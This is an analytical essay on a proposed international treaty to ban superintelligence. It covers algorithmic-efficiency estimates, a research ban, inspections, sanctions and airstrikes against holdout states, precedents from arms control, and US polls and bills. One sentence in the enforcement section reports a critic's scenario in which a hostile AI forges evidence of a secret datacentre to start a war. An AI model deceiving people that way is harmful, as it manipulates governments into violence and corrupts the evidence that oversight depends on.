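The threefold figure, which the MIRI agreement's drafters use, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the performance, size, training data and release dates of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later training has since become much more important.

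Ho has since criticised his own estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The estimate assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different approach. They combined 1,324 test results from 179 models into a single ability score for each model, and related the score to training compute:

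ability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more computing, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. Estimating k required models that differed in size but not in method, and enough data could be found for only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. The computing needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But the Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of four and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from one (no progress) to 50.

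The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. He chose several levels of ability and, for each, measured how fast the smallest training run that had reached it shrank between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

The rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between twofold and 200-fold. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took the wide range as a sign that the method was unreliable, and suspected that developers had tuned newer models to do well on the tests. The commenter still agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress, and expected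 the computing needed for one level to fall about 13-fold over the following year.

| Improvement per year | H100s needed after one year | After two years | After three years | Years until a 10²⁴ FLOP run could match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 3.5 |
| 16-fold | 1 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 2.2 |
| 60-fold | 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.00007 | 1.5 |

Scher measured how quickly developers match abilities that others have already achieved. This is easier than achieving them first, partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But distillation gives the small model few abilities that the large one lacks. Scher's figures are therefore better evidence of how soon a hidden project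 could match today's best models than of how soon it could surpass them.

The rate of progress beyond today's models matters more for a ban on superintelligence, and it is harder to measure. Ho's best guess for progress in general is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Some other estimates are three- or fourfold, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that their agreement is misleading, because some measure the cost of training models and others measure the cost of running them.

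### Whether small projects benefit as much as large ones

The table assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Ho and Denain's team made the same assumption and said they had too little data to test it.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against it. They trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the previous decade. Together, the improvements they tested made training about eight times more efficient. Adding others from published research still gave a total gain of less than 100 times, while Ho's 2024 paper had estimated a gain of 22,000 times for the same period.

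Most of the difference seems to come from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the older design, the LSTM, grew from eightfold to 29-fold as the models in the experiments improved. By extrapolation, it would be about 350-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023. For runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that that decade's algorithmic progress may have amounted to a factor of 20, less than the improvement in chips.

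The extrapolation is long, because none of the experiments used more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP. But a later experiment, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026), also found slow progress in small models. Patel and Han combined published training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Efficiency improved only 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, it would be about 14 years before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match Grok 4.

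The MIRI agreement's limit is high compared with the scale of these experiments, which makes the results less reassuring for the agreement than they first appear. That limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is 100,000 times larger than Patel and Han's largest run and nearly 80 times the size at which the transformer's advantage reached 350-fold. A project at the limit would get most of the benefit of the methods that work best at scale. The limit would offer extra protection only if future improvements needed much more than 10²⁴ FLOP to work well, and nobody knows whether they will.

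A training limit might also slow the discovery of new methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that if an improvement helps only large models, researchers may not notice it until they train one. A researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has also said that many ideas look good in small tests and then fail in large ones. Without large tests, researchers would find it harder to tell good ideas from bad.

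It is unclear how much this would slow them. Ho notes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Patel and Han likewise found that better data had contributed a factor of 12 since 2019, while better model designs and training methods had contributed a factor of only 3.7. They think data quality may matter less for very large models, but a hidden project would train small ones.

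### What the ban on research would cover

Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the MIRI agreement both call for a ban on some AI research, because models could keep improving through better methods even if hardware were limited. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. A similar invention could make a safe hardware limit unsafe with almost no warning. They also think much better methods must be possible, because people learn from far less data than current models need.

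Article VIII of their agreement would restrict four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computing it needs
- methods for training outside monitored facilities, such as distributed training, or for evading the FLOP limits
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Chip research is on the list because more efficient chips use less electricity, which would make a secret datacentre easier to hide. The agreement would still encourage research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, as long as the research did not make AI more capable in general.

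A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would sort the restricted work into two classes. Scientists could continue "controlled" research if their government monitored it and let the division review it. Governments would have to prevent "banned" research, and could not fund, teach, publish or host it. The wording is broad so that nobody can escape the ban by dividing a project between countries, such as when a company in one country has an employee in a second who operates chips in a third. The draft does not assign topics to the two classes, and the division could change the boundary between them later.

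The ban would also apply to legal training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would check that developers used only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. If this worked, developers could still train legal models, but those models would stop improving, and the decay shown in the table would apply only to secret projects.

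### How anyone would check

Article IX would require each country to have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, told them what was forbidden and punished violations. It would also provide a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. The United States and China could interview researchers, follow where former AI researchers were working and place auditors in organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from banned research. A researcher's own government could sit in on the interviews.

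Article X would protect whistleblowers and their families from dismissal, prosecution and other retaliation. Confidentiality agreements could not stop them from reporting violations, and member states would offer them asylum.

Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Watching 5,000 people would probably stop a large company from continuing in secret. It would be much less likely to catch a talented student unknown to any agency, or a government that had coached its researchers for interviews.

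### Precedents in American law

The closest precedent is the "born secret" doctrine in American nuclear law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government decides to release it. This applies even if a private citizen works it out without seeing any government document.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the doctrine violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case as moot before the Court could rule.

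Encryption is a more discouraging precedent. The US government treated it as a military technology until 1996 and restricted its export, and under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 it has placed secrecy orders on hundreds of patents related to cryptography. Strong encryption spread anyway. AI research is more like encryption than bomb-making, because it consists largely of mathematics and code that people can copy and does not require a rare material like enriched uranium. But it does require chips for testing, which gives governments some control they lacked over encryption.

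Scientists have occasionally accepted limits without being forced to. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to perform certain experiments with DNA, such as copying genes from highly dangerous organisms. From 1994, governments also funded peaceful work for former Soviet nuclear scientists, through an international centre, so that the scientists would not sell their skills. Paying 5,000 AI researchers to change fields would cost little compared with the chips, although many of them would give up very high salaries.

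### Objections to the ban

The most obvious objection to the ban is that it would restrict free inquiry and free speech. Governments could punish people for publishing or teaching ideas, and Scher and colleagues say the penalties might have to be severe. They suggest that states consider extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. But they expect most researchers would rather obey the law and keep their careers, so governments could begin with restrictions on funding and publication. These would be much less harsh and might remove most of the benefit that secret projects get from open research.

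Whether the ban is worth the loss of freedom depends on how much risk it would remove beyond what the limits on chips and training already remove. Someone who believes that a few more years of open research could let a small group kill everyone will probably accept that loss.

The boundaries of the ban are also vague. A better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train any model, and the researcher who finds it often could not have known this in advance. Much recent progress has come from better ways of selecting and cleaning text, which many companies do for ordinary reasons. The Research Controls division could answer questions about particular projects, but cautious universities might avoid whole fields rather than wait for a ruling. Scher and colleagues hope the ban would do little harm outside AI, but accept that it might have to be fairly broad within the field.

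The vagueness is a particular problem for safety research. The agreement is supposed to last until researchers know how to give a superintelligence the right goals, and many of them study how existing models work. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that this kind of study could reveal how to build more efficient AI. A strict ban could therefore delay the discoveries needed to end the halt, while a lenient one could allow dangerous ones. Treating such work as controlled research and keeping its results secret might be a reasonable compromise, although secrecy would make it harder for other scientists to find mistakes.

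The ban would be weakest against work that needs few chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could develop a different approach to AI without anyone noticing, such as methods modelled on the brain or evolution, or the hand-written rules of early AI research. The agreement could extend the ban to such fields if they looked likely to produce superintelligence, but the hardware limits would provide little protection if one of them succeeded on a small computer. Decades of work on these approaches have produced much less success than current methods, so they are probably a smaller risk than steady improvement in current methods.

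An imperfect ban could still be useful. If it slowed efficiency gains from sixfold to twofold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need nine years to match Grok 4 instead of three and a half. But such a run would stay below Grok 4's level for 20 years only if efficiency improved by no more than about 36% a year, and Patel and Han measured 57% a year even in small models. Grok 4 is not a superintelligence, so matching it would not be a disaster in itself, and the limits might remain useful after that point. Nobody can say for how long without knowing how much computing a superintelligence needs.

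### What happens when a halt ends

Critics of a halt also worry about "overhang", a stock of better chips and methods that developers could not use during the halt and would all use at once when it ended. Suppose training stopped for ten years, but chip prices fell by 30% a year and methods became three times as efficient each year. After the halt, a company could buy 35 times as much computing for the same money and get 59,000 times as much out of each FLOP. Its first large training run would match one that cost two million times as much with the old chips and methods. AI might then pass through several dangerous stages in months, leaving people little time to notice problems and respond.

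Without the halt, developers would have used each improvement as it arrived and would probably have reached the same level years earlier, so the halt would not make AI more advanced than it would otherwise have been. The objection is that progress after a halt would be more sudden, and researchers would have had fewer intermediate models to learn from. This matters a lot to people who expect to make AI safe by finding and fixing problems in each new model, but less to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect the methods that work on weaker models to fail on the first superintelligence.

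The research ban would reduce the overhang as well as slow the decay of the limits. If it held progress in methods to 1.3-fold a year and chips stopped getting cheaper, the same ten-year halt would leave an overhang of about 14-fold instead of two-million-fold. The Executive Council's power to cap chip production would also keep owners from stockpiling huge amounts of hardware. People who object to a halt because of overhang therefore have some reason to prefer one that includes a research ban, even though it is more intrusive.

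Methods that work only at large scale complicate this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until developers have enough computing power to use them. In that case, researchers could accumulate a decade of ideas that made little difference to the small models they were allowed to train, and nobody would know how powerful those ideas were until the first large run. But researchers who could not test ideas at scale would probably find fewer good ones, so the jump might be smaller than the calculation above suggests.

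If governments ended the halt deliberately, they could limit the jump by raising the training threshold in small steps and testing the models at each step. This would be easier if a single, internationally monitored project were ready before the restrictions were lifted, as Scher and colleagues would want. If the agreement collapsed, nobody could require small steps. Rival governments would have a strong incentive to use all their chips and all the new methods immediately, and they would probably have more of both the longer the halt had lasted.

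## Enforcement against states that refuse

Inspectors can look for cheating only in countries that let them in. A government that stayed outside the agreement, or left it, could openly build a large datacentre and train whatever it liked there. Most arms-control treaties survive a few such holdouts, but a ban on superintelligence might not, because its supporters believe that a single superintelligence would kill people everywhere, wherever it was built.

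In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky sorts dangerous products by how far their harm reaches. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would normally leave the decision to them. Cigarette smoke harms people nearby, so cities and countries can try different rules. A product that kills people on the other side of the world is a matter for treaties. After he made this argument to the supporters of a national halt to new datacentres, they added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

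The ban would not need every country's signature. A country with no AI chips could stay out without endangering anyone, as long as nobody supplied it with them. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could persuade nearly all other states to join, and could suppress dangerous AI development in the rest. The ban would have to cover every large cluster of chips, including those in countries that had never agreed to it.

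### Whether fear would be enough

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that no government that understood the danger would want to build superintelligence. North Korea defied international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders do not want to die. The page suggests that people who expect some state to defect are imagining a leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It concedes that a reckless state might accept those odds but puts the true danger far higher than 5%.

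The argument is weak here because many experts put the risk at around 10%, much closer to the reckless leader's odds than to Yudkowsky and Soares's. Leaders would have to believe both that superintelligence is dangerous and that nobody, including their own scientists, could control it.

The proposal also relies on deterrence. If the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all made clear that they would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival, even a leader who disagreed would probably not risk it.

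### The steps in the MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues would begin with ordinary pressure and keep force as a last resort.

| Measure | Who can order it |
|---|---|
| Refusing to sell AI chips and chipmaking machines to outsiders | The default for all members |
| Extra monitoring of a member, or making it give up AI hardware | The Executive Council |
| Trade sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans | Any government; the Council can call for sanctions |
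| Action by the United Nations | The Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto |
| Cyberattacks, seizure of chips, military strikes | Any member, with a review by the Council afterwards |

Article XI covers disputes between members. A government accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The accuser could then ask the Council for help, including a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving it. Both governments would have to accept the inspectors. No country would receive more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

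These deadlines are short for diplomacy, but they leave time for a large amount of computing. In the six days allowed, five for an explanation and one for access, 100,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the estimated training compute of GPT-4. A government that suspected a site this large could request an inspection immediately, but the United States or China could veto it.

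Article XII would let a member act alone if it had credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, was trying or about to try to develop superintelligence in violation of the rules. The permitted "Protective Actions" range from cyberattacks to destroying AI hardware with military force. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

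The draft also limits how a government could use force. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting, why, and what would make it stop. It could not use the action to take territory, overthrow a government or seize resources. It would have to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical" and stop once the coalition certified that the dangerous work had ended. Other members would promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression.

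The Council would judge the action only afterward, and the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself, while a smaller member could not. A country outside the agreement would not have promised to tolerate an attack and would probably regard it as an act of war.

The legal basis for using force against a state that refuses is doubtful. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Building a datacentre is not an armed attack. Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but others reject even that right.

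A government could also be wrong about the facts. Outsiders cannot see whether a datacentre's owner is aiming at superintelligence. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. One critic of Yudkowsky's proposals adds that a hostile AI could forge evidence of a secret datacentre to start a war.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the threat of force unstated. They would state it explicitly because deterrence works better when everyone knows what will happen, and because a written rule can set limits.

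A country that left the agreement would still be subject to Protective Actions. Article XV would allow a country to withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, a condition that also appears in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, the country would have to hand over its covered chip clusters and chipmaking machines or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues did not readily find an earlier treaty that requires so much of a departing member.

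A small country might comply. If the United States or China left the agreement, it would most likely be because it no longer trusted the other, and it would then be very unwilling to surrender millions of chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger methods that they left out of the draft. Each government could have a switch that permanently disabled the other's clusters, or new chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. Both methods would work only if a determined state could not alter the hardware.

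### What Yudkowsky has said about airstrikes

In a 2023 article in TIME, Yudkowsky argued that governments should fear a violation of the ban more than "a shooting conflict between nations". If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted them to put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing a full nuclear exchange, and said allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange if that would reduce the risk from large training runs.

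Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. He replied that he meant conventional strikes, and that the allies should carry them out even if the other country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He admitted that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to declare in advance that it would attack a country that had not signed its treaty, since most treaties bind only their members. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. He said he did not expect governments to adopt the policy.

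The 2025 book likewise argues that governments must be prepared to bomb unregistered datacentres even at the risk of nuclear war, because "datacenters can kill more people than nuclear weapons". Its website adds that saving humanity would justify limited military action, or even war if the other side escalated. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a hostile review, objects that this would have "a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war" and doubts that China would stand by while the United States attacked North Korea over AI research.

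In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky considers what should happen if North Korea, which may have about 50 nuclear bombs, stole chips and built an unmonitored datacentre. He says diplomats should tell North Korea's leaders that the datacentre terrifies both the United States and China, and that conventional weapons will destroy it unless they shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would answer with nuclear weapons, because it would not survive the response, but he would not let that possibility stop the strike.

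He wants governments to make such threats plainly, because wars can start when one side doesn't understand what the other will fight over. On one historical view, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic warnings as a sign that it would not fight.

Yudkowsky wrote the essay after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI head Sam Altman. He accepts that every law rests on force, but he distinguishes state force from individual violence because people can learn what the law forbids and avoid punishment by obeying it, just as they can avoid prison by paying their taxes. Obeying rules doesn't protect them from strangers who decide on their own whom to attack. He wants Altman to have nothing to fear except the law, which would forbid him and everyone else to build superintelligence.

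One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states always provide it. In the English Civil War, for instance, Parliament fought Charles I because he was breaking the country's accepted rules.

This objection has more force against airstrikes than against ordinary policing. Within a country, a court can decide whether the police acted lawfully. Under Article XII, the same government would judge the evidence and order the strike. A country outside the agreement could avoid attack by not building the datacentre, so the threat would be predictable, but it would have had no say in setting the limit.

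### Threats against a nuclear power

A critic of the 2023 article asks readers to imagine China's leader threatening to bomb Silicon Valley's datacentres unless the United States dismantles OpenAI and bans AI research within six months. The critic puts the chance that the United States would comply below 1%. Its leaders would probably think China was bluffing, and would fear that giving in would invite further demands. They might speed up their research and hide their datacentres. China would then have to back down or start a war between nuclear powers.

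Defenders of the proposal reply that the threat would come from a coalition whose members had accepted the same ban, after diplomacy and sanctions had failed. That makes it less like blackmail, and a small country would probably give in. They also point out that neither the Osirak attack nor Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria led to a wider war. But Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons, and the critic's objection still applies to a country that has them.

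The same critic argues that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war could find better options, such as cutting off a holdout's internet connections and chip supply and spending enormous sums on safety research. Members of the MIRI agreement would already try most forms of pressure before using force. If that pressure failed, they would still have to decide whether to attack.

The critic also thinks it would be wrong to bomb a country such as Uganda for training a medical AI if it had never signed the treaty. The agreement could allow medical projects and let non-signatories rent monitored chips, which should make a conflict over such a project easy to avoid. But these provisions would not resolve the moral objection to attacking a country for breaking a rule it never accepted.

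The nuclear risk worth accepting depends on what the particular datacentre could do. Suppose a strike had a 5% chance of causing a nuclear war that killed two billion people, which is 100 million deaths on average. With about eight billion people alive, the strike would save more lives on average than it took if it removed more than a 1.25% chance of human extinction. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's views would accept such a strike on a site about to train a superintelligence.

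A site that could only match Grok 4 would add very little danger, since Grok 4 already exists. Most violations of the MIRI agreement's deliberately low limits would not justify any serious risk of nuclear war. A nuclear-armed government would know this and could exceed the limits in small steps, none worth a war by itself. The coalition would have to decide where to stop it without knowing where the danger began.

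A strike could also come too late. A datacentre is easier to destroy than a laboratory under a mountain because it needs power lines and cooling equipment that are hard to protect, but once training has finished, the owner can copy the model. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes, which fits on a portable disk.

### When a great power cheats

Another critic, answering Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, argues that international law cannot prevent extinction because powerful countries ignore it when their interests are strong enough. In 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders in exchange for its giving up the nuclear warheads on its territory. Russia seized part of the country in 2014 and invaded the rest in 2022, and no other power sent its own forces to fight on Ukraine's side.

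The critic adds that nuclear deterrence worked because both sides expected to lose a nuclear war, whereas many leaders think they could win a race to superintelligence and will act on that belief even if it is wrong. A weak treaty might then stop the most careful company while an authoritarian government continued in secret.

People who replied to the critic noted that Western countries had sent Ukraine large amounts of military aid, although nobody thinks the war threatens all of humanity. They added that national laws are useful even though governments enforce them unevenly. One of them guessed that a flawed treaty would gain at least a decade, unless some other state bought up the chips and the scientists. Scher and colleagues estimated only a couple of years.

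The Soviet biological weapons programme is a harder case for supporters of a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, and the Soviet Union violated it until the early 1990s by running a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western intelligence failed to detect the programme for most of that time. The convention had no inspectors, so the case is a stronger argument for strict verification than for giving up on treaties. It also shows that a large secret project can go many years without an effective whistleblower.

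### Deterrence without a treaty

Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage, without any treaty. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would disrupt its AI projects, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking its datacentres. Each country would expect this and hold back. To keep the situation stable, governments would explain in advance how they would escalate, put datacentres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happened inside them. They would also track AI chips to keep them from terrorists.

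The arrangement would need much less trust than a treaty. A government would only have to fear its rival's power, as most governments already do, and would not have to believe that superintelligence kills everyone.

Nuclear deterrence, however, depends on retaliation for an attack that everybody would notice. Under MAIM, a country would have to detect a secret project and stop it before it succeeded. Without an agreed training limit, one government's ordinary project might look to another like an attempt at domination, and each would have to guess when to attack. Two countries that advanced at the same pace might also leave each other alone until both had superintelligence, an outcome Yudkowsky and Soares would expect to be just as deadly. MIRI's researchers considered this kind of stand-off and judged it too dangerous.

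The MIRI agreement would still depend partly on the same threat. Scher and colleagues want chips kept in a limited number of monitored places, partly so that they are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. Compared with MAIM, the agreement would add a clear limit and inspectors who could warn of a violation early.

### What earlier treaties suggest

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent. Every member of the United Nations has joined it. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members and paid poorer countries to switch, much as the MIRI agreement would withhold chips from non-members and reward members with access to them. A few companies made most of the chemicals, as a few now make most of the chips.

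Manufacturers found affordable substitutes for the chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol, but a government that wanted superintelligence would be unlikely to accept today's AI as a substitute. Small violations of the protocol also do little harm, and scientists can detect them by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. A secret training run would leave no such trace in the air, and it might do its damage before anyone could respond.

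The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates materials that ordinary industry needs, as a chip agreement would. Its inspectors visit commercial factories, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Yet Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. The convention also allows challenge inspections, the model for those in the MIRI agreement, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may hesitate to accuse each other formally even when they have the right to. Chemical weapons are also of limited use to a modern army, so the great powers had much less to lose by giving them up than they would by giving up more advanced AI.

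The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It has kept its weapons despite UN sanctions.

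Yudkowsky considers this record a success, because many people in the 1940s and 1950s thought that only a world dictatorship could stop nuclear weapons from spreading to every country. Even North Korea did not test a weapon until 21 years after it joined the treaty. Enriched uranium, like AI chips, is hard to make, and countries can use nuclear power while inspectors check that they do not build bombs. But humanity has survived four more countries getting nuclear weapons, whereas a single failure to stop superintelligence could be fatal. The nuclear treaty also let the strongest countries keep their weapons, while a ban on superintelligence would restrict those countries most.

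Governments have sometimes used force to stop nuclear programmes, mainly against countries without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and historians disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or pushed Iraq into a larger secret programme. In 2010 the Stuxnet computer virus, reportedly an American and Israeli weapon, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Nobody has bombed North Korea's nuclear sites, so a state that refused limits on AI hardware and already had nuclear weapons would have good reason to think it was safe from attack.

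Rival naval powers agreed to limit their number of battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, but they got around the limit by competing to build cruisers. A limit on AI training might similarly lead governments to put more effort into algorithms and inference. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty, and the limits ended two years later. Rivals had time to respond because new battleships took years to build, whereas a country that left the MIRI agreement and kept its chips could start training immediately.

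The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow resemble the proposed agreement most closely, because each side checked the other's compliance despite deep distrust. They also show that such an agreement can collapse when a main party loses interest. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles had no expiry date, but the United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia stopped observing its remaining self-imposed limits in 2025. Both countries still had enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so neither had to respond immediately. If the United States or China left an agreement on superintelligence, the other might have only months to choose between restarting its own programme, sabotaging its rival's and risking a war.

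## Whether governments are likely to adopt such limits

The MIRI agreement could take effect only if the United States and China both signed it. By December 2026, neither government had endorsed a ban on superintelligence or a cap on AI hardware, and President Trump had publicly rejected international limits on AI. Yet most Americans think AI is developing too fast, two members of Congress have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Texas and New York have paused new datacentres. Some new American law on AI looks likely, but a treaty limiting chips looks very unlikely before Trump leaves office in January 2029.

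### Public opinion

In a 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". Around eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, compared with slightly under half who said the same about competing with China.

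People can have these worries without wanting to limit chips. A truck driver in Minnesota told the reporters that he worried most about losing his job, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night. The MIRI agreement might not protect him, because its Council could exempt models for self-driving vehicles.

Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, more than chose Congress (24%) or the president (11%). Voters who want companies to regulate themselves are unlikely to want foreign inspectors in those companies' datacentres.

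Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported on an older poll with a question closer to a ban. YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans in September 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, and 63% of voters said that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. Some of them might change their minds if they heard that a ban could stop most new general-purpose models for decades. Congress has passed no such law in the three years since, so majority support has evidently not been enough to get one passed.

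### Company leaders who want to slow down

In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, leading figures at AI companies asked for the US government's help. According to mtslive in *America First*, the letter started a debate about slowing AI so that alignment research, and perhaps the economy, could catch up. In September, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The Indian news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators.

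This is unusual, because companies rarely ask governments to help slow their own industry. But slowing the race is a much smaller request than a ban, and none of Amodei's three proposals would cap anyone's hardware. The support is also conditional. A draft bill from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), quotes several AI leaders as evidence of the danger. It reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had also paused, and that Amodei would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

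Such a promise requires nothing of a company until its rivals agree to stop. It could still matter in a negotiation, because a treaty with inspectors is one way to meet that condition. A president who wanted a treaty could point out that the heads of two leading companies had already accepted the principle of stopping if their rivals did.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills before Congress would regulate advanced AI, but only one would forbid superintelligence. *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026) describes most of these bills.

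| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Limit on training or chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (Democrat), Obernolte (Republican) | Require safety reports; let the government halt the release of riskier models | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Require ways to shut down advanced systems; let the government order a slowdown or shutdown | None in advance |
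| Stop Rogue AI Act | Lawler (Republican) | Set standards for tracking and controlling AI agents | None |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran (Republican) | Require companies to report security breaches and incidents | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced development until a new department has issued rules | Pause from 10²⁵ FLOP |
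| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders (independent), Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | Stop the building and upgrading of AI datacentres | New hardware only |

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, says that violating the ban could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence worldwide. The bill does not name a treaty partner, but an agreement without China would achieve little.

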